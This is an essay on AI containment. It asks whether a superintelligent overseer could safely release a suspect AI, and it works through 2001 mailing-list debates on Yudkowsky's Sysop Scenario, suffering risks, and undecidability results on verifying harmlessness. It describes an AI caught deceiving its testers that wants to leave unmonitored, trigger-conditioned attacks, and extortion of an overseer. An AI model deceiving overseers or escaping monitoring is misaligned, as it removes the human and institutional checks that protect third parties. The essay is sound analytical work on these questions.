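# Could a Friendly superintelligence safely release an AI from its oversight?

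## What is the dilemma, and where did it come from?

A Friendly superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human that reliably acts for the good of others. Suppose it oversees a second AI that may be dangerous, and the second AI asks to be released. The dilemma is whether the superintelligence could safely agree. This question belongs to the ethics and theory of AI containment, and a version of it came up on internet mailing lists in 2001.

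Suppose a laboratory builds an AI, catches it lying to its testers, and hands it to a superintelligence for safekeeping. The AI spends the next ten years on a sealed bank of computers, doing mathematics and harming nobody. Then it asks for a ship, enough matter to build a home around another star, and a promise that nothing will follow it. The superintelligence thinks the AI would most likely keep to itself, but it cannot be sure, and it is even less sure about what the AI might build ten thousand years from now. The superintelligence offers to send a monitor along, but the AI replies that it would not have left if it were still being monitored.

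The superintelligence in this story is the overseer. It watches the contained AI, which can act only where the overseer can see and stop it. Release means letting the contained AI act where the overseer can no longer see or stop it. The offer of a monitor is an offer of escorted release, in which the AI travels and acts freely and the monitor steps in only against serious harm. Once released, the AI might copy itself, alter the copies or design new minds, and those might do the same. All of them are its descendants. Third parties are everyone else the release could harm, including minds that do not yet exist.

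### Friendliness and containment

The capital F in "Friendly" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2001 was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His nearly book-length treatise *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined a Friendly AI by its outward behaviour, as one that benefits humans and does not harm them, even after it has far surpassed them. How its goals work internally is a separate design question. The treatise defined superintelligence as ability enormously beyond that of humans. A weak superintelligence thinks as humans do but much faster, while a strong one exceeds humans roughly as humans exceed chimpanzees. For the case above, it matters less which grade the overseer has reached than that it is also well ahead of the AI it oversees.

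Most writing on containment is about whether humans can confine an AI that may be smarter than they are by keeping it on an isolated computer. Yudkowsky advised designers to make the cautious assumption that nobody can forcibly constrain an AI. He also ruled out any design that depends on the AI staying unintelligent or believing something false.

A superintelligence may find it easy to contain a less capable AI, which leaves the question of whether it should keep doing so. Human guards can justify refusing to release an AI by saying that their own lives are at stake and that they do not understand what they are guarding. A superintelligence lacks that excuse and has little to fear for itself, so if it refuses, it has to refuse for the sake of third parties. Carl Feynman raised the question of release for human jailers on SL4, a mailing list for discussing superintelligence, on 15 June 2001,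 the day *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* came out. He observed that an effective jail for an AI must be one its keepers can open, and asked when they should open it.

### The Sysop Scenario

Yudkowsky himself imagined an overseer for everyone, not just a jailer. He reached this idea through Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1998), in which most people live as software inside "polises", computers a few metres across that each house trillions of minds or more. The polises leave one another in peace, and Yudkowsky asked why they should. A single aggressor is enough to start a war, and it wins if weapons beat defences at the limit of technology.

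He thought the result would be worse if defences beat weapons. The ruling class of some polis might create and torture trillions of victims, and nobody outside could break in to help them. He called this the "hell polis" problem.

He also doubted that a peaceful league of polises could come about. In Yudkowsky's example, every AI that grows past the human level founds a polis under its own rules. The first fourteen include twelve good AIs and two "evil solipsists", and the fifteenth is an aggressor that swallows everyone not already behind a superintelligence's defences. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. If each new AI has an independent probability *p* of being an aggressor, the probability of at least one aggressor among *n* of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a hundred, that is about 63 per cent for a hundred AIs and over 99 per cent for five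 hundred. The conclusion depends on *n* continuing to grow while *p* does not fall, and Yudkowsky offered no estimate of either.

Yudkowsky's answer to both problems was a single operating system underneath all the matter in the Solar System, and later underneath all of human space. He called it the Sysop, short for system operator, the person who runs a shared computer. His glossary describes it as "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". On an ordinary computer, a program that needs to write to the disk sends a request to the operating system through a fixed set of commands, the application programming interface (API), and the operating system either carries out the request or returns an error. Matter works the same way in the Sysop Scenario. You own your share of it and do what you like with it, but everything you do passes through the Sysop, and an act that would violate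 someone's rights fails. In Yudkowsky's example, a man who dislikes interference notices nothing until he tries to turn his matter into a laser aimed at your house, when he gets an "illegal operation" error. The Sysop would also refuse to kill someone on request, or to upload a person into a computer against their will.

Communities could still run under their own rules on top of the underlying system, but the Sysop would step in if any of them created a mind in order to abuse it. Yudkowsky expected the Sysop to keep a presence even on an Earth reserved for people who refuse new technology, "utterly unobtrusive, one hopes, but still there", partly so that nobody there could build an AI to torment on a home computer. The Sysop therefore exists both to protect minds like the contained AI and to protect others from them.

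### The argument of March 2001

Three months before version 1.0 of the treatise appeared, Yudkowsky defended the scenario on the Extropians list, whose members hoped that technology would lift the limits on human life. On 15 March, Robert Bradbury asked how anyone would know or enforce what other people did with their "computronium", matter arranged for computing. Yudkowsky (2001) gave the answer about the API and its errors in the thread *How To Live In A Simulation*. Half an hour later, Gordon Worley objected in *Sysop vs. Liberty* (Worley, 2001) that even if his nanobots made his own computronium, the Sysop would forbid him to use it as he liked. He said he would rather live free at the risk of destruction than live in a cage, safe from nearly everything.

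Yudkowsky had a stock reply to complaints of this sort, which he called his Standing Challenge. He asked objectors to name one concrete thing that they should be able to do and that a Sysop would stop them from doing. He did not accept intangibles, such as wanting full control of one's nanobots; the objector had to name something to do with them. Bradbury (2001) answered that evening in the same thread with a deliberately ugly example, a conscious companion built to take herself apart after twenty-four hours, with a false memory of having agreed to it. Yudkowsky thought this was probably child abuse but admitted that he was not certain. Another member, Emlyn, protested that nobody could meet the challenge, since nobody knew what a Sysop would forbid. Yudkowsky replied that the issue was how far one expects the Sysop to decide such cases correctly.

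That reply shows that the challenge assumes the listener already trusts the Sysop's judgement. The challenge also doesn't account for a resident who wants to go unwatched but plans to do nothing forbidden. He has no concrete act to name, and the control he wants is the kind that the challenge excludes as intangible.

Justin Corwin wanted to simulate some minds at or slightly below the human level to study a point in game theory. Most of them would be hurt along the way, and all of them would die when he reclaimed the matter at the end. He asked whether the Sysop would return an error and, if so, why he could not just run away. Yudkowsky replied that Corwin would have to run the experiment at a coarser grain, so that no real person came into being. Leaving would not get around this, because the starship would be made of matter from the Solar System, all of which is "SysopMatter". Corwin would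 probably be SysopMatter too, though Yudkowsky supposed that an unmodified biological body could safely do without. Whatever Corwin built on reaching Centauri, he would build with SysopMatter tools, which produce more SysopMatter, and he would see no sign of this until he tried to torture somebody.

The starship answer explains only why Corwin could not get away. His own example shows why he should not be allowed to. He wanted to leave so that he could treat minds with no other protector in a way the Sysop had refused to allow. The answer still lets him go to Centauri, settle there and build what he likes, provided he does not go alone.

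Jim Fehlinger (2001), also writing in *Sysop vs. Liberty*, was uneasy about a guardian that would have to out-think its clients for ever, and he asked about exits that no starship could provide. Could one person fork off a universe of his own and leave the Sysop and everyone else irrevocably behind? Could he take a friend? Could all the clients agree unanimously to leave the Sysop? Each kind of departure puts different people at risk. One person leaving alone endangers only himself and any minds he goes on to create. Two friends can also hurt each other. If everybody leaves, the Sysop has no one left to protect except those who are not born yet, who had no vote.

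Yudkowsky replied thirteen minutes after the starship message. He quoted Fehlinger's three questions but, instead of answering each one, described a single circumstance in which people could leave. He wrote that a Sysop is a Friendly superintelligence that has concluded it can best serve Friendliness by being a Sysop. If a disaster broke that arrangement, on the scale of the collapse of a simulated universe in another Egan novel, *Permutation City*, the superintelligence would give up the role, and anyone who wished could leave in a "lifeboat", free of the Sysop. Torture and child abuse might then return to the universe, a risk Yudkowsky accepted because in this hypothetical everyone would otherwise die. He considered such a disaster totally implausible.

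A later reply on the list, in a thread titled *Stem Cell Debate*, described a more ordinary exit. Residents could get rid of the Sysop at any time if they first convinced it that this was the most Friendly thing to do. Both exits depend on the overseer's judgement.

### A prediction

Yudkowsky repeatedly denied that the Sysop scenario was a design he meant to build. He told Fehlinger that it followed from Friendliness together with his own model of reality, and was not intrinsic to Friendliness. The treatise likewise describes being a Sysop as a means to other goals, desirable only as long as it is expected to turn out well. If someone showed that neither the run of cards nor the hell polis was a real problem, or that a Sysop would not help with them, Yudkowsky would have lost his reason for expecting one. In December 2001, when the novelist and critic Damien Broderick complained that the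 idea was offensive under any name, Yudkowsky wrote in the thread *The Politics of Dancing*, "It's a *prediction*, not a *decision*". The first Friendly superintelligence, not its programmers, would decide whether anything of the kind was needed.

The Sysop Scenario therefore cannot settle whether an overseer should ever release anyone. It is a forecast of what an overseer would conclude, and it rests on two factual claims, that unwatched minds would eventually include a terrible one and that nobody could undo the harm afterwards. If an overseer found either claim false in a particular case, no standing rule would stop it from releasing that AI.

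### When the one who wants to leave is under suspicion

Worley, Corwin and Fehlinger were speaking as ordinary residents who expected to live under a Sysop and did not much like the prospect. The Sysop would watch them because it watches everyone. Corwin's experiment was hardly innocent, but no one would have thought worse of him than of his neighbours unless he announced it. The situation differs in several ways when the one seeking release is an AI that has already given cause for alarm.

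The residents start from a far better position than the contained AI. They can go anywhere in the Solar System and may travel further, so each of them in effect already has escorted release. If they are refused anything more, they lack only the knowledge that they are alone. The contained AI is confined to a sealed bank of computers, and if the overseer refuses it any release, it goes without nearly everything that a resident takes for granted. Following the starship answer, the overseer's natural first offer is the one in the opening case, a ship with a monitor aboard. The difficulty arises when the AI finds that offer insufficient.

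The evidence also concerns this AI in particular. The overseer can require everybody to live with a silent monitor without judging anyone individually, but refusing to release this AI requires a judgment about it, which could be wrong. The case for refusing may also be stronger, because the relevant probability is the one that remains after the lying and the ten quiet years, and it may well be much higher than the small *p* that applies to any newcomer. If the AI makes descendants after it has gone, each one adds a further risk that nobody is monitoring.

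Neither of the exceptions Yudkowsky allowed applies to the contained AI. He thought an unmodified human body could go without SysopMatter, presumably because a body without advanced tools can do so little, whereas this AI could do a great deal. The other exception, the lifeboat, was for people who would otherwise die, and nobody dies if the AI stays contained.

### The dilemma in four premises

The conflict can now stand as a short list.

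1. If the overseer releases the contained AI, the AI or its descendants may seriously harm third parties.
2. As long as the overseer can see and stop what the AI does, it has not released the AI.
3. The AI may have a claim to leave, in which case keeping it would wrong it.
4. The overseer cares about all of them: the AI, its descendants and the third parties.

Premises 1 and 4 give the overseer a reason to refuse to release the AI, while premises 3 and 4 give it a reason to agree. Premise 2 rules out the compromise of releasing the AI but still monitoring it. The four premises are consistent with one another, so they don't form a paradox, but whichever course the overseer takes, it may fail someone it cares about.

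The word "may" matters in premises 1 and 3 because the case is hard only while the overseer doubts both whether the AI would harm people and whether the AI itself can be wronged. An overseer would refuse to release an AI that it knew would go on to torture people, and few would blame the overseer. It would also have no reason to risk releasing an AI that it knew had no feelings and could not be wronged.

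The hell polis supports premise 1 more strongly than the aggressor does, because an AI that flies off and never troubles its old neighbours can still do enormous harm to minds it creates. Premise 2 is close to a definition, and anyone who rejects it is arguing that the AI needs something other than release in this strict sense. Yudkowsky himself gave early support to premise 3. Four days after the starship message, he wrote that every conscious being is a citizen with a right to exist for its own purposes, and that a mind which wakes up inside somebody's simulation cannot be forced to stay there. In his view, making a mind gives the maker no right to command it. Later the same day he told Bradbury that making the mind feeble would not get round this, since all minds, weak or strong, are independent unless they choose otherwise. He presented these views as his best guesses about what Friendliness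 would lead to, and claimed no authority to lay down the rules. When asked how to detect consciousness, he replied that he did not know. So even on the most generous view in the 2001 debate, the AI's claim depends on whether it is conscious.

The citizenship rule seems lopsided next to the starship answer, because a created mind may leave its creator but no one may leave the Sysop. Yudkowsky would not have seen a conflict, because in his view the Sysop commands no one and only blocks coercion. A contained AI might reasonably ask what its right to leave amounts to if it would be under the same oversight wherever it went.

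### Which premise each way out denies

Three proposals challenge premise 1, the claim that release is dangerous. First, the overseer might examine the AI so thoroughly beforehand that no serious doubt about its safety remains. Second, it might send the AI somewhere so remote that nothing it does can reach anyone. The extreme case is causal isolation, in which nothing done on either side can affect the other. Fehlinger's private universe was a proposal of this kind. The hell polis is the standing objection to it, because distance protects the neighbours but not the minds that the AI creates after it arrives. Third, the overseer might make harm physically impossible and then stop watching. Yudkowsky toyed with this idea in December 2001, when he imagined that the first Friendly superintelligence had made "some quiet adjustments to the laws of physics", after which nobody could hurt anybody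 without consent. It is debatable whether an AI that lives under laws its former overseer wrote has escaped that overseer's control.

Escorted release denies premise 2. Its defender holds that an AI has left in every way that matters if it can go where it likes and do anything short of serious harm, with a monitor it never notices. This was essentially Yudkowsky's position about the residents. He told Broderick that your love affairs might as well be happening outside the light cone of the Solar System for all the Sysop would care about them. The position is weak because the monitor could interfere at any time, even if it seldom does, and people on the Extropians list were already objecting to that power in 2001.

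One can deny premise 3 in two ways. The first is to argue that the AI lacks moral status, meaning that it doesn't matter for its own sake and so can't be wronged. The overseer then owes it nothing. The second is to argue that the AI has moral status but loses its claim to leave when it becomes a danger to others. Containing it is then like quarantine, and the overseer still owes the AI as good a life as it can have while contained.

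Denying premise 4 means assuming a different overseer. The definition at the start of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* mentions only benefit and harm to humans, so a superintelligence that was Friendly in only that sense could keep the AI locked up forever without qualms. One that cared only about the AI could release it without qualms. Neither fits the mind in the opening case, or the universe of citizens that Yudkowsky was describing by the middle of March.

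The remaining way out is to accept all four premises but reject the inference, which people often make without noticing, that an act is forbidden because it might harm someone. Nobody lives by that rule, since parents raise children who may grow up to kill and courts release prisoners who may reoffend. An overseer reasoning this way would weigh the chance and size of the harm against the wrong of keeping the AI, and would release it once the risk was low enough. It would need a risk threshold it could defend to the third parties, some of whom do not exist yet and cannot be asked.

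## Who could be harmed if the AI left?

Before the overseer can decide how much risk to accept on behalf of third parties, it has to know who they are and how the AI could harm them. The first group is those who stay behind, on Earth or wherever else the overseer keeps watch. The second is civilisations or animals that the AI might encounter elsewhere. The third is minds that the AI could create to study or use, and keep inside a simulation they cannot leave. The fourth is the copies, successors and workers that it builds to act in the world. Every mind the AI designs is technically one of its descendants, but those inside a simulation need separate treatment because they can suffer harm but cannot pass it on.

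### Those who stay behind

An AI that left on bad terms might return stronger and attack. It would start with one ship against an overseer that already holds a solar system, so it would have to grow faster than the overseer for a long time before an attack made sense. Even if it never attacked, it might keep settling around new stars until it or its descendants occupied some that the people it left had hoped to use. The AI in the opening case wants a home around one star, which would be a tiny loss to them. How much they eventually lose depends on whether the AI and its descendants ever stop expanding.

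In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone, a doctoral student writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed events that could ruin a civilisation however many stars it had settled. One is vacuum decay. Empty space may be only temporarily stable, and if so, a violent enough experiment could tip a small region into a more stable state. That region would expand at the speed of light, tearing apart all matter in its path without warning. Another is a self-replicating probe built to find and destroy inhabited systems. Stone guessed that there is a 50 per cent chance that vacuum decay is possible. He had no doubt that self-replicating machines are possible, and gave them a 75 per cent chance of being able to end a galactic civilisation.

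A single settlement could start such an event by accident, out of malice or, as Stone thought most likely, to end enormous suffering somewhere. His arithmetic is like that of Yudkowsky's run of cards, with time added. If each of *n* independent settlements has a probability *p* per century of starting a catastrophe, the probability that all of them avoid it for *t* centuries is (1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* and *t* grow. If *p* is one in a billion, then over a thousand centuries one settlement has about a one in a million chance of starting a catastrophe, while a million settlements have a 63 per cent chance. On these figures, nearly all the danger in releasing one AI comes from the settlements its descendants might found.

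Stone wanted to ban interstellar travel until there was a system of government that could spread with the settlers or ahead of them, and detect and stop any preparations for a catastrophe. He said some of his requirements basically described God. They also describe the Sysop fairly well, and an AI released from oversight is the kind of settler he wanted to prevent from leaving.

Several people who replied to Stone thought he had overstated the danger. The philosopher Toby Ord agreed that independent settlements multiply the risk, but added that they also serve as backups for one another. In his model, each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying itself and a one in a million chance of destroying everyone. The risk to the whole civilisation is about 10 per cent per century with one planet and about 1 per cent with two. It is lowest at around six planets, then climbs to 63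 per cent at a million. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a few independent settlements could make everybody safer. A suspect AI would be a poor backup, though, because the model assumes that survivors restore what the others have lost, and the AI might not.

Michael St Jules objected that Stone treated the chances as more independent than they are. If the laws of physics rule out vacuum decay, no number of settlements will ever cause it, so the total risk can't be higher than the probability that such catastrophes are possible. In a follow-up, *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), Stone put the probability that they are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at between 20 and 70 per cent, an estimate that varied from day to day. Even 20 per cent is high for something irreversible, but the estimate is a personal guess about physics that nobody has worked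 out.

For the less exotic dangers, much depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage across interstellar distances. In 2025 Stone expected attackers to win, while Lukas Finnveden, one of his critics, thought defenders were more likely to have the advantage. A weapon fired from very far away has to concentrate its energy on a tiny area, and a target that keeps moving unpredictably will be somewhere else when the energy arrives. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives another reason. An invading ship has to slow down at its destination, where it cannot count on any equipment to help it stop. It must therefore carry its braking fuel, and the attacker must accelerate that fuel too. If braking takes nine tonnes of fuel for each tonne of ship, the attacker has to launch ten tonnes for every one that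 arrives. By 2026 Stone also thought that defenders have the advantage.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave Stone a more practical answer. He expected people to find some way of enforcing laws in space, such as sending AI monitors along with the travellers. This kind of escorted release may well answer Stone's worry about human settlers, but it doesn't show that an AI could safely leave without an escort.

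### Strangers elsewhere

Nobody has yet found a civilisation beyond Earth, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) that very advanced beings probably exist somewhere, partly because the universe may be infinite and we may be living in somebody's simulation. He calls it arguably unlikely, however, that the observable universe contains any other civilisation. He uses the term "cosmic host" for the beings whose preferences and agreements prevail on the largest scale.

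The members of this host may have norms for dealing with one another, and Bostrom thinks a newcomer would have moral as well as self-interested reasons to respect them. He compares the newcomer to a passenger in a railway sleeping compartment. If the others have all asked for the window to stay open, the passenger may have a moral reason not to shut it, even if he is strong enough to do so. Bostrom extends this to any independent superintelligence that human civilisation produces, and says humans should aim to make it a "good cosmic citizen", which cooperates with others and doesn't push its own interests too hard. An overseer that released the contained AI would take on a similar responsibility, because the AI might come into conflict with members of the host, who had never agreed to receive it.

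Bostrom suspects that the host would care less about what a new AI wants than about how willing it is to cooperate, which depends partly on how easily it is satisfied. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. An AI with similar tastes has little reason to risk what it has in a fight. An AI that valued each extra galaxy as much as the first would consider the two offers equally good, and would gamble if the odds were slightly better.

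Beings who set norms for the cosmos can presumably protect themselves, and no ship could reach those in other universes. Weaker strangers have the most to fear, such as the animals on some planet or a civilisation that has not yet left its home planet. Finnveden made a similar point about the killer probes in a scenario that Stone quoted. Those probes strike civilisations before they have developed advanced technology, whereas Finnveden thought that an advanced civilisation could probably detect and destroy them in time.

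The AI may have no wish to harm any of these strangers. If it left because it disliked being watched, it has a reason to avoid inhabited systems. Its descendants may not share that reason if they have never had an overseer.

### Minds it makes for its own use

Justin Corwin proposed an experiment that would hurt simulated people as a side effect and then erase them. Yudkowsky asked how he would like to find out that he was a modelled mind in someone's imagination, with no citizenship rights. He then told Corwin to use a coarser simulation, which he did not expect to cause him any difficulty. Four days later, Yudkowsky told Robert Bradbury to run historical simulations with "zombies", figures that act like people but experience nothing. Bradbury had complained that under such rules everybody would make things that looked and talked like conscious beings but did not legally count as conscious.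 Yudkowsky replied that this was exactly how it should be.

This solution works only if somebody can tell a zombie from a person, which Yudkowsky had admitted he didn't know how to do. After release, the AI would have to make the distinction itself, with nobody to check its judgement. It would have an incentive to class people as zombies, because it could then use them however it liked. The coarser simulation may also be no use for some experiments. For example, a model without distress might give the wrong answer about how people behave under extreme distress.

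Corwin's plan involved both hurting and killing his subjects, and only the killing could easily have been avoided. Bostrom notes that someone who stops running a digital mind may be able to store it and restart it later. Corwin could have archived his subjects instead of erasing them. This would have required matter to store them, and they would still have suffered.

### Can consent be built in?

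Bradbury's conscious companion would not complain when her day ended, because she would remember having consented. Yudkowsky was not certain that this was wrong, and he looked for a version that might be acceptable. He suggested that somewhere on Earth there might be a woman who has come to believe, through natural growth and without coercion or false beliefs, that she wouldn't mind being copied, altered, used and erased if it made someone else a little happy. Anybody could then borrow a copy of her, modify it to suit themselves and erase it whenever they liked. Yudkowsky thought there would be nothing morally wrong with this, even if it might horrify people of his own time.

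Consent can make an act permissible because the person who gives it could have refused. Bradbury's companion never had that chance. She remembers agreeing, but she never did, and a false memory of agreeing doesn't authorise anything. If her maker instead left out the memory and designed her to sincerely say yes when he asked, she would really have agreed. But he would have chosen her character to get that answer and discarded any design that refused, so her agreement would be no evidence that the arrangement is acceptable to anyone but him.

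The trouble with the companion's consent is that her maker benefits from the answer he built into her, and she has only a day to reach a different one. Having her character shaped by someone else wouldn't be enough to rule out consent, since parents shape their children's characters and the children still grow up able to consent. Yudkowsky's volunteer avoids both problems because she formed her view over years and not for the borrower's convenience. But Yudkowsky also allows the borrower to modify her copy, which brings both problems back. A borrower who changes the copy's wishes has designed a new person's opinions, and even changing something else might remove whatever made the original woman willing.

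An unmodified copy could still change its mind. Yudkowsky told Bradbury that anyone who wants to simulate himself and later take the simulation back must decide this in advance and stick to the decision when he becomes the simulation. Such a copy at least remembers a decision that really took place. But in the same message, Yudkowsky said that nobody may even tap a mind that doesn't want to be tapped. The earlier decision guarantees nothing if the copy is free to withdraw, and holding the copy to it after a change of mind would mean erasing a person who is asking to live.

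A safer rule would be to ask the copy again just before the end, and to stop if it says no. An overseer could enforce that rule, but minds inside a released AI's simulation would have to rely on the AI to ask honestly and accept the answer. An overseer also couldn't learn much by questioning them later, because an AI that can design minds can design ones that will say they agreed.

### Mindcrime and suffering on a vast scale

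Thirteen years after Corwin's message, Bostrom discussed a much larger version of Corwin's experiment in *Superintelligence* (2014), under the name "mind crime". Sotala and Gloor (2017) summarise the case in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. An AI simulates human beings in enough detail to make them conscious, puts them into various situations to learn about psychology and society, and then destroys them. Sotala and Gloor suggest further motives. An AI might simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate whether it will meet other civilisations, and so repeat the suffering of wild animals. It might also mistreat minds, or threaten to, to extort something from an opponent who cares about them. The overseer is by definition such an opponent, and the AI could put pressure on it from light years away with just a believable message.

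Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk as the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. They distinguish between worlds where a small fraction of an enormous population suffers terribly and worlds where miserable lives outnumber happy ones, either at some point or over all of history. A flourishing civilisation could therefore still contain astronomical suffering.

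One cited estimate is that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a trillion of those were in torment, that would be ten trillion minds, many times the number of humans who have ever lived. The AI in the opening case wants only one star, but that would be enough for harm on this scale.

It is uncertain whether anything like this would happen. Sotala and Gloor say that if the creators of a superintelligence gave every living person a planet or a galaxy with no rules about what happens there, widespread cruelty would be practically guaranteed. This resembles releasing an AI, but the example depends on billions of owners, some of whom would enjoy hurting others. A single AI may have no such desire. Sotala and Gloor also report Ben West's argument that people who cause suffering on a large scale are generally lazy rather than evil. For example, people keep animals in factory farms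 because that is the cheapest way to produce meat, and they might stop if growing it from cells became cheaper. An AI might likewise use unconscious models whenever those took fewer resources.

A harmless motive therefore removes only part of the risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes suffering that someone intends from "incidental" suffering, a by-product of some other large project. Corwin's experiment would have caused the incidental kind. An AI with no ill will could also cause it if it needed a detailed simulation and did not care what the simulated subjects felt.

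All of this remains conjecture. Nobody has shown that a computer program can suffer, and Sotala and Gloor put no probabilities on the routes they describe. If programs cannot suffer, an AI that created only programs could not commit mindcrime. But that would also weaken the AI's own claim to leave, because it is presumably a program too.

A defender's advantage in space would make matters worse for these minds. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit, points out that anyone who wants a peaceful future should hope that defenders have the edge, since attackers would then have little to gain from violence. Aviel Parrack writes in a reply to Stone that he once found this thought comforting, but changed his mind when he realised that nobody could then stop a splinter civilisation from torturing its inhabitants, as in the hell polis but on the scale of a solar system.

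### Its own descendants

An AI that settled a new system by itself would need workers, which it could build or copy. Sotala and Gloor note that evolution seems to have produced pain because pain guides behaviour, and that pain might be the simplest way to do this. A designer interested only in results could therefore make workers that feel pain. Sotala and Gloor also cite Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific reactions such as flight, while positive ones encourage play and the gradual building of skills and friendships. An AI that wanted to stay in control might therefore find fear useful in its workers, but not joy. How common such workers would be depends on how simple a mind can be and still suffer, which nobody knows.

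An AI with good intentions could still cause harm. Sotala and Gloor describe a superintelligence that wants to maximize total happiness and believes that 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost for each second of delay in settling space. Because designing robots that don't suffer would take longer, it might send out robots that do.

Some descendants would probably fare better. An exact copy starts out with the AI's wishes, and the AI may care about its successors as parents care about their children. But unless something restrains them, lines of descent that put all their resources into growth may crowd out those that have other uses for them, as Parrack feared would happen among civilisations in his reply to Stone. The descendants who lost out would have no overseer to appeal to, because the AI gave up that protection on their behalf before they existed.

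### If the AI never came back

If the overseer could be certain that the AI would never return, the AI itself could not attack the people who stayed behind. They could still be harmed by its descendants, by a threat sent by radio, or by vacuum decay spreading from elsewhere. If the overseer could rule those out too, the people who stayed behind would be safe.

The AI's staying away would not protect any strangers it could reach in the part of the galaxy where it settled. The minds it simulated and the descendants it built would be at risk wherever it went, because it would create them there. The further away it settled, the longer it would take for the overseer to learn that they needed help and for any help to arrive.

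## Could the overseer know beforehand that the AI is safe?

Because help might arrive far too late, the overseer has good reason to determine whether the AI is safe before the AI leaves. It could look for a proof that the AI will never cause serious harm, simulate what the AI would do after release, or test the AI and judge it by its behaviour.

### Threats that nobody can compute

On 3 August 2001, members of the mailing-list thread *Sysops and enlightened despots* argued about whether a Sysop could reliably recognise danger. The futurist Anders Sandberg (2001) thought some threats are probably undecidable, meaning that no finite amount of computing can establish whether they are dangerous. A Sysop would then have to either keep everybody within a limited range of technologies and cultures or allow some undecidable risks. He added that the Sysop might run into such a threat while looking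 for others, and that the threat could kill everyone because the Sysop had kept people from dispersing.

Brian Atkins (2001), of the Singularity Institute, replied by asking for an example. He thought a Sysop could simulate anything it came across to find out what it does, unless the thing was "bigger" than the Sysop. The Sysop would only have to do this once for each new thing, because it would then store the "recipe".

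The contained AI is smaller than its overseer, so the overseer can use Atkins's method to answer questions about a fixed period. For example, it can simulate the AI's first century to find out whether the AI would attack anyone in that time. But even a million simulated years without an attack wouldn't show that the AI would never attack anyone.

In 1936, Alan Turing studied a question of this kind, now known as the halting problem. Given a program and its input, will the program eventually stop? If it does, you can find out by running it, but if it doesn't, you may wait forever without learning the answer. Turing proved that no single program can answer correctly in every case. If such a program, H, existed, you could write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, so H would be wrong about D whichever answer it gave.

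One example of the sort Atkins asked for is an AI that behaves impeccably while it searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory, and attacks if it ever finds one. Most mathematicians are confident that there is no contradiction, in which case the AI is harmless forever. But Kurt Gödel showed that if these axioms are consistent, they can't be used to prove their own consistency, so an overseer that reasons only from them can't prove the AI harmless. Simulating the AI for longer wouldn't help either. The overseer could adopt stronger axioms, but it would then have to trust those. Sandberg was therefore right that undecidable threats are possible, though few people would worry about this one.

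In *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, posted to the SL4 list, Powell (2009) pointed out that the halting problem is unsolvable only for computers with infinite memory. A computer with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ possible states. If it receives no outside input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the cycle forever. An observer who has watched it run for more than 2ⁿ steps therefore knows that it will never stop. But 300 bits, barely enough to store a short sentence, already give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The argument also no longer applies once the AI leaves, because it will then receive outside input and can build itself more memory.

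### Rice's theorem and harm

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result from stopping to almost everything else a program might do. His theorem concerns properties of the function a program computes, meaning the outputs it gives for each input, regardless of how its code produces them. A property is trivial if every program has it or none does. It is decidable if a single procedure can tell, for every program, whether the program has it. As Fox (2024) states the theorem in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, such a property is decidable if and only if it is trivial.

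The proof turns any checker for a nontrivial property into a solution to the halting problem. Call the property P, and suppose that a program that never produces any output lacks it. (If such a program has P, the same argument works for the property of lacking P.) Since P is nontrivial, some program G has it. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program N that runs T on I, ignores the result, and then does whatever G does.

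If T stops, N behaves exactly like G and has P. If T never stops, N never reaches G, produces no output and lacks P. A checker that could always determine whether N has P could therefore always determine whether T stops, which Turing showed is impossible.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to a problem very like the overseer's. They asked whether human experts, testing a superintelligence in perfect confinement to decide whether to let it out, could verify that it was harmless. In their proof, a program N runs another program T on an input I and then calls a function named HarmHumans(), so N harms people if and only if T stops. No procedure can decide for every program and input whether the program will stop, so none can decide in every case whether running it will harm anyone.

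To extend this to superintelligence, they assumed that a superintelligent machine can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. Checking the machine then means checking every program it might run. They concluded that nobody can compute a solution to the containment problem, and that the best anyone can hope for is a small but positive error rate.

The result concerns a guard that must stop the AI whenever it would do harm and let it act whenever it would not. It doesn't cover an overseer that never releases any AI, or one that releases only the AIs it can show to be safe, because neither tries to let every harmless AI act. The second kind of overseer could avoid ever releasing a dangerous AI by mistake, but it would also refuse to release harmless AIs that couldn't demonstrate their safety.

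Fox adds that Rice's theorem doesn't cover every fact about a program. For example, it is easy to check whether a Turing machine has exactly ten internal states, although some machines do and others don't. This matters for mindcrime because two programs can give identical outputs even when only one of them gets its answers by simulating a person in agony. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to that difference, but the overseer would still have to tell a person from a zombie.

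### All programs and one program

An overseer only needs to judge the one AI in front of it, whose code it can read, not every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, compares the situation to mathematics. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. The response also gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes. Anyone who reads its code can see that the statement is true. Porter's *noncomputability* (2001), posted on SL4 nine days before Sandberg's message, had made the same point, that there are endless particular cases in which it is easy to work out whether a program stops.

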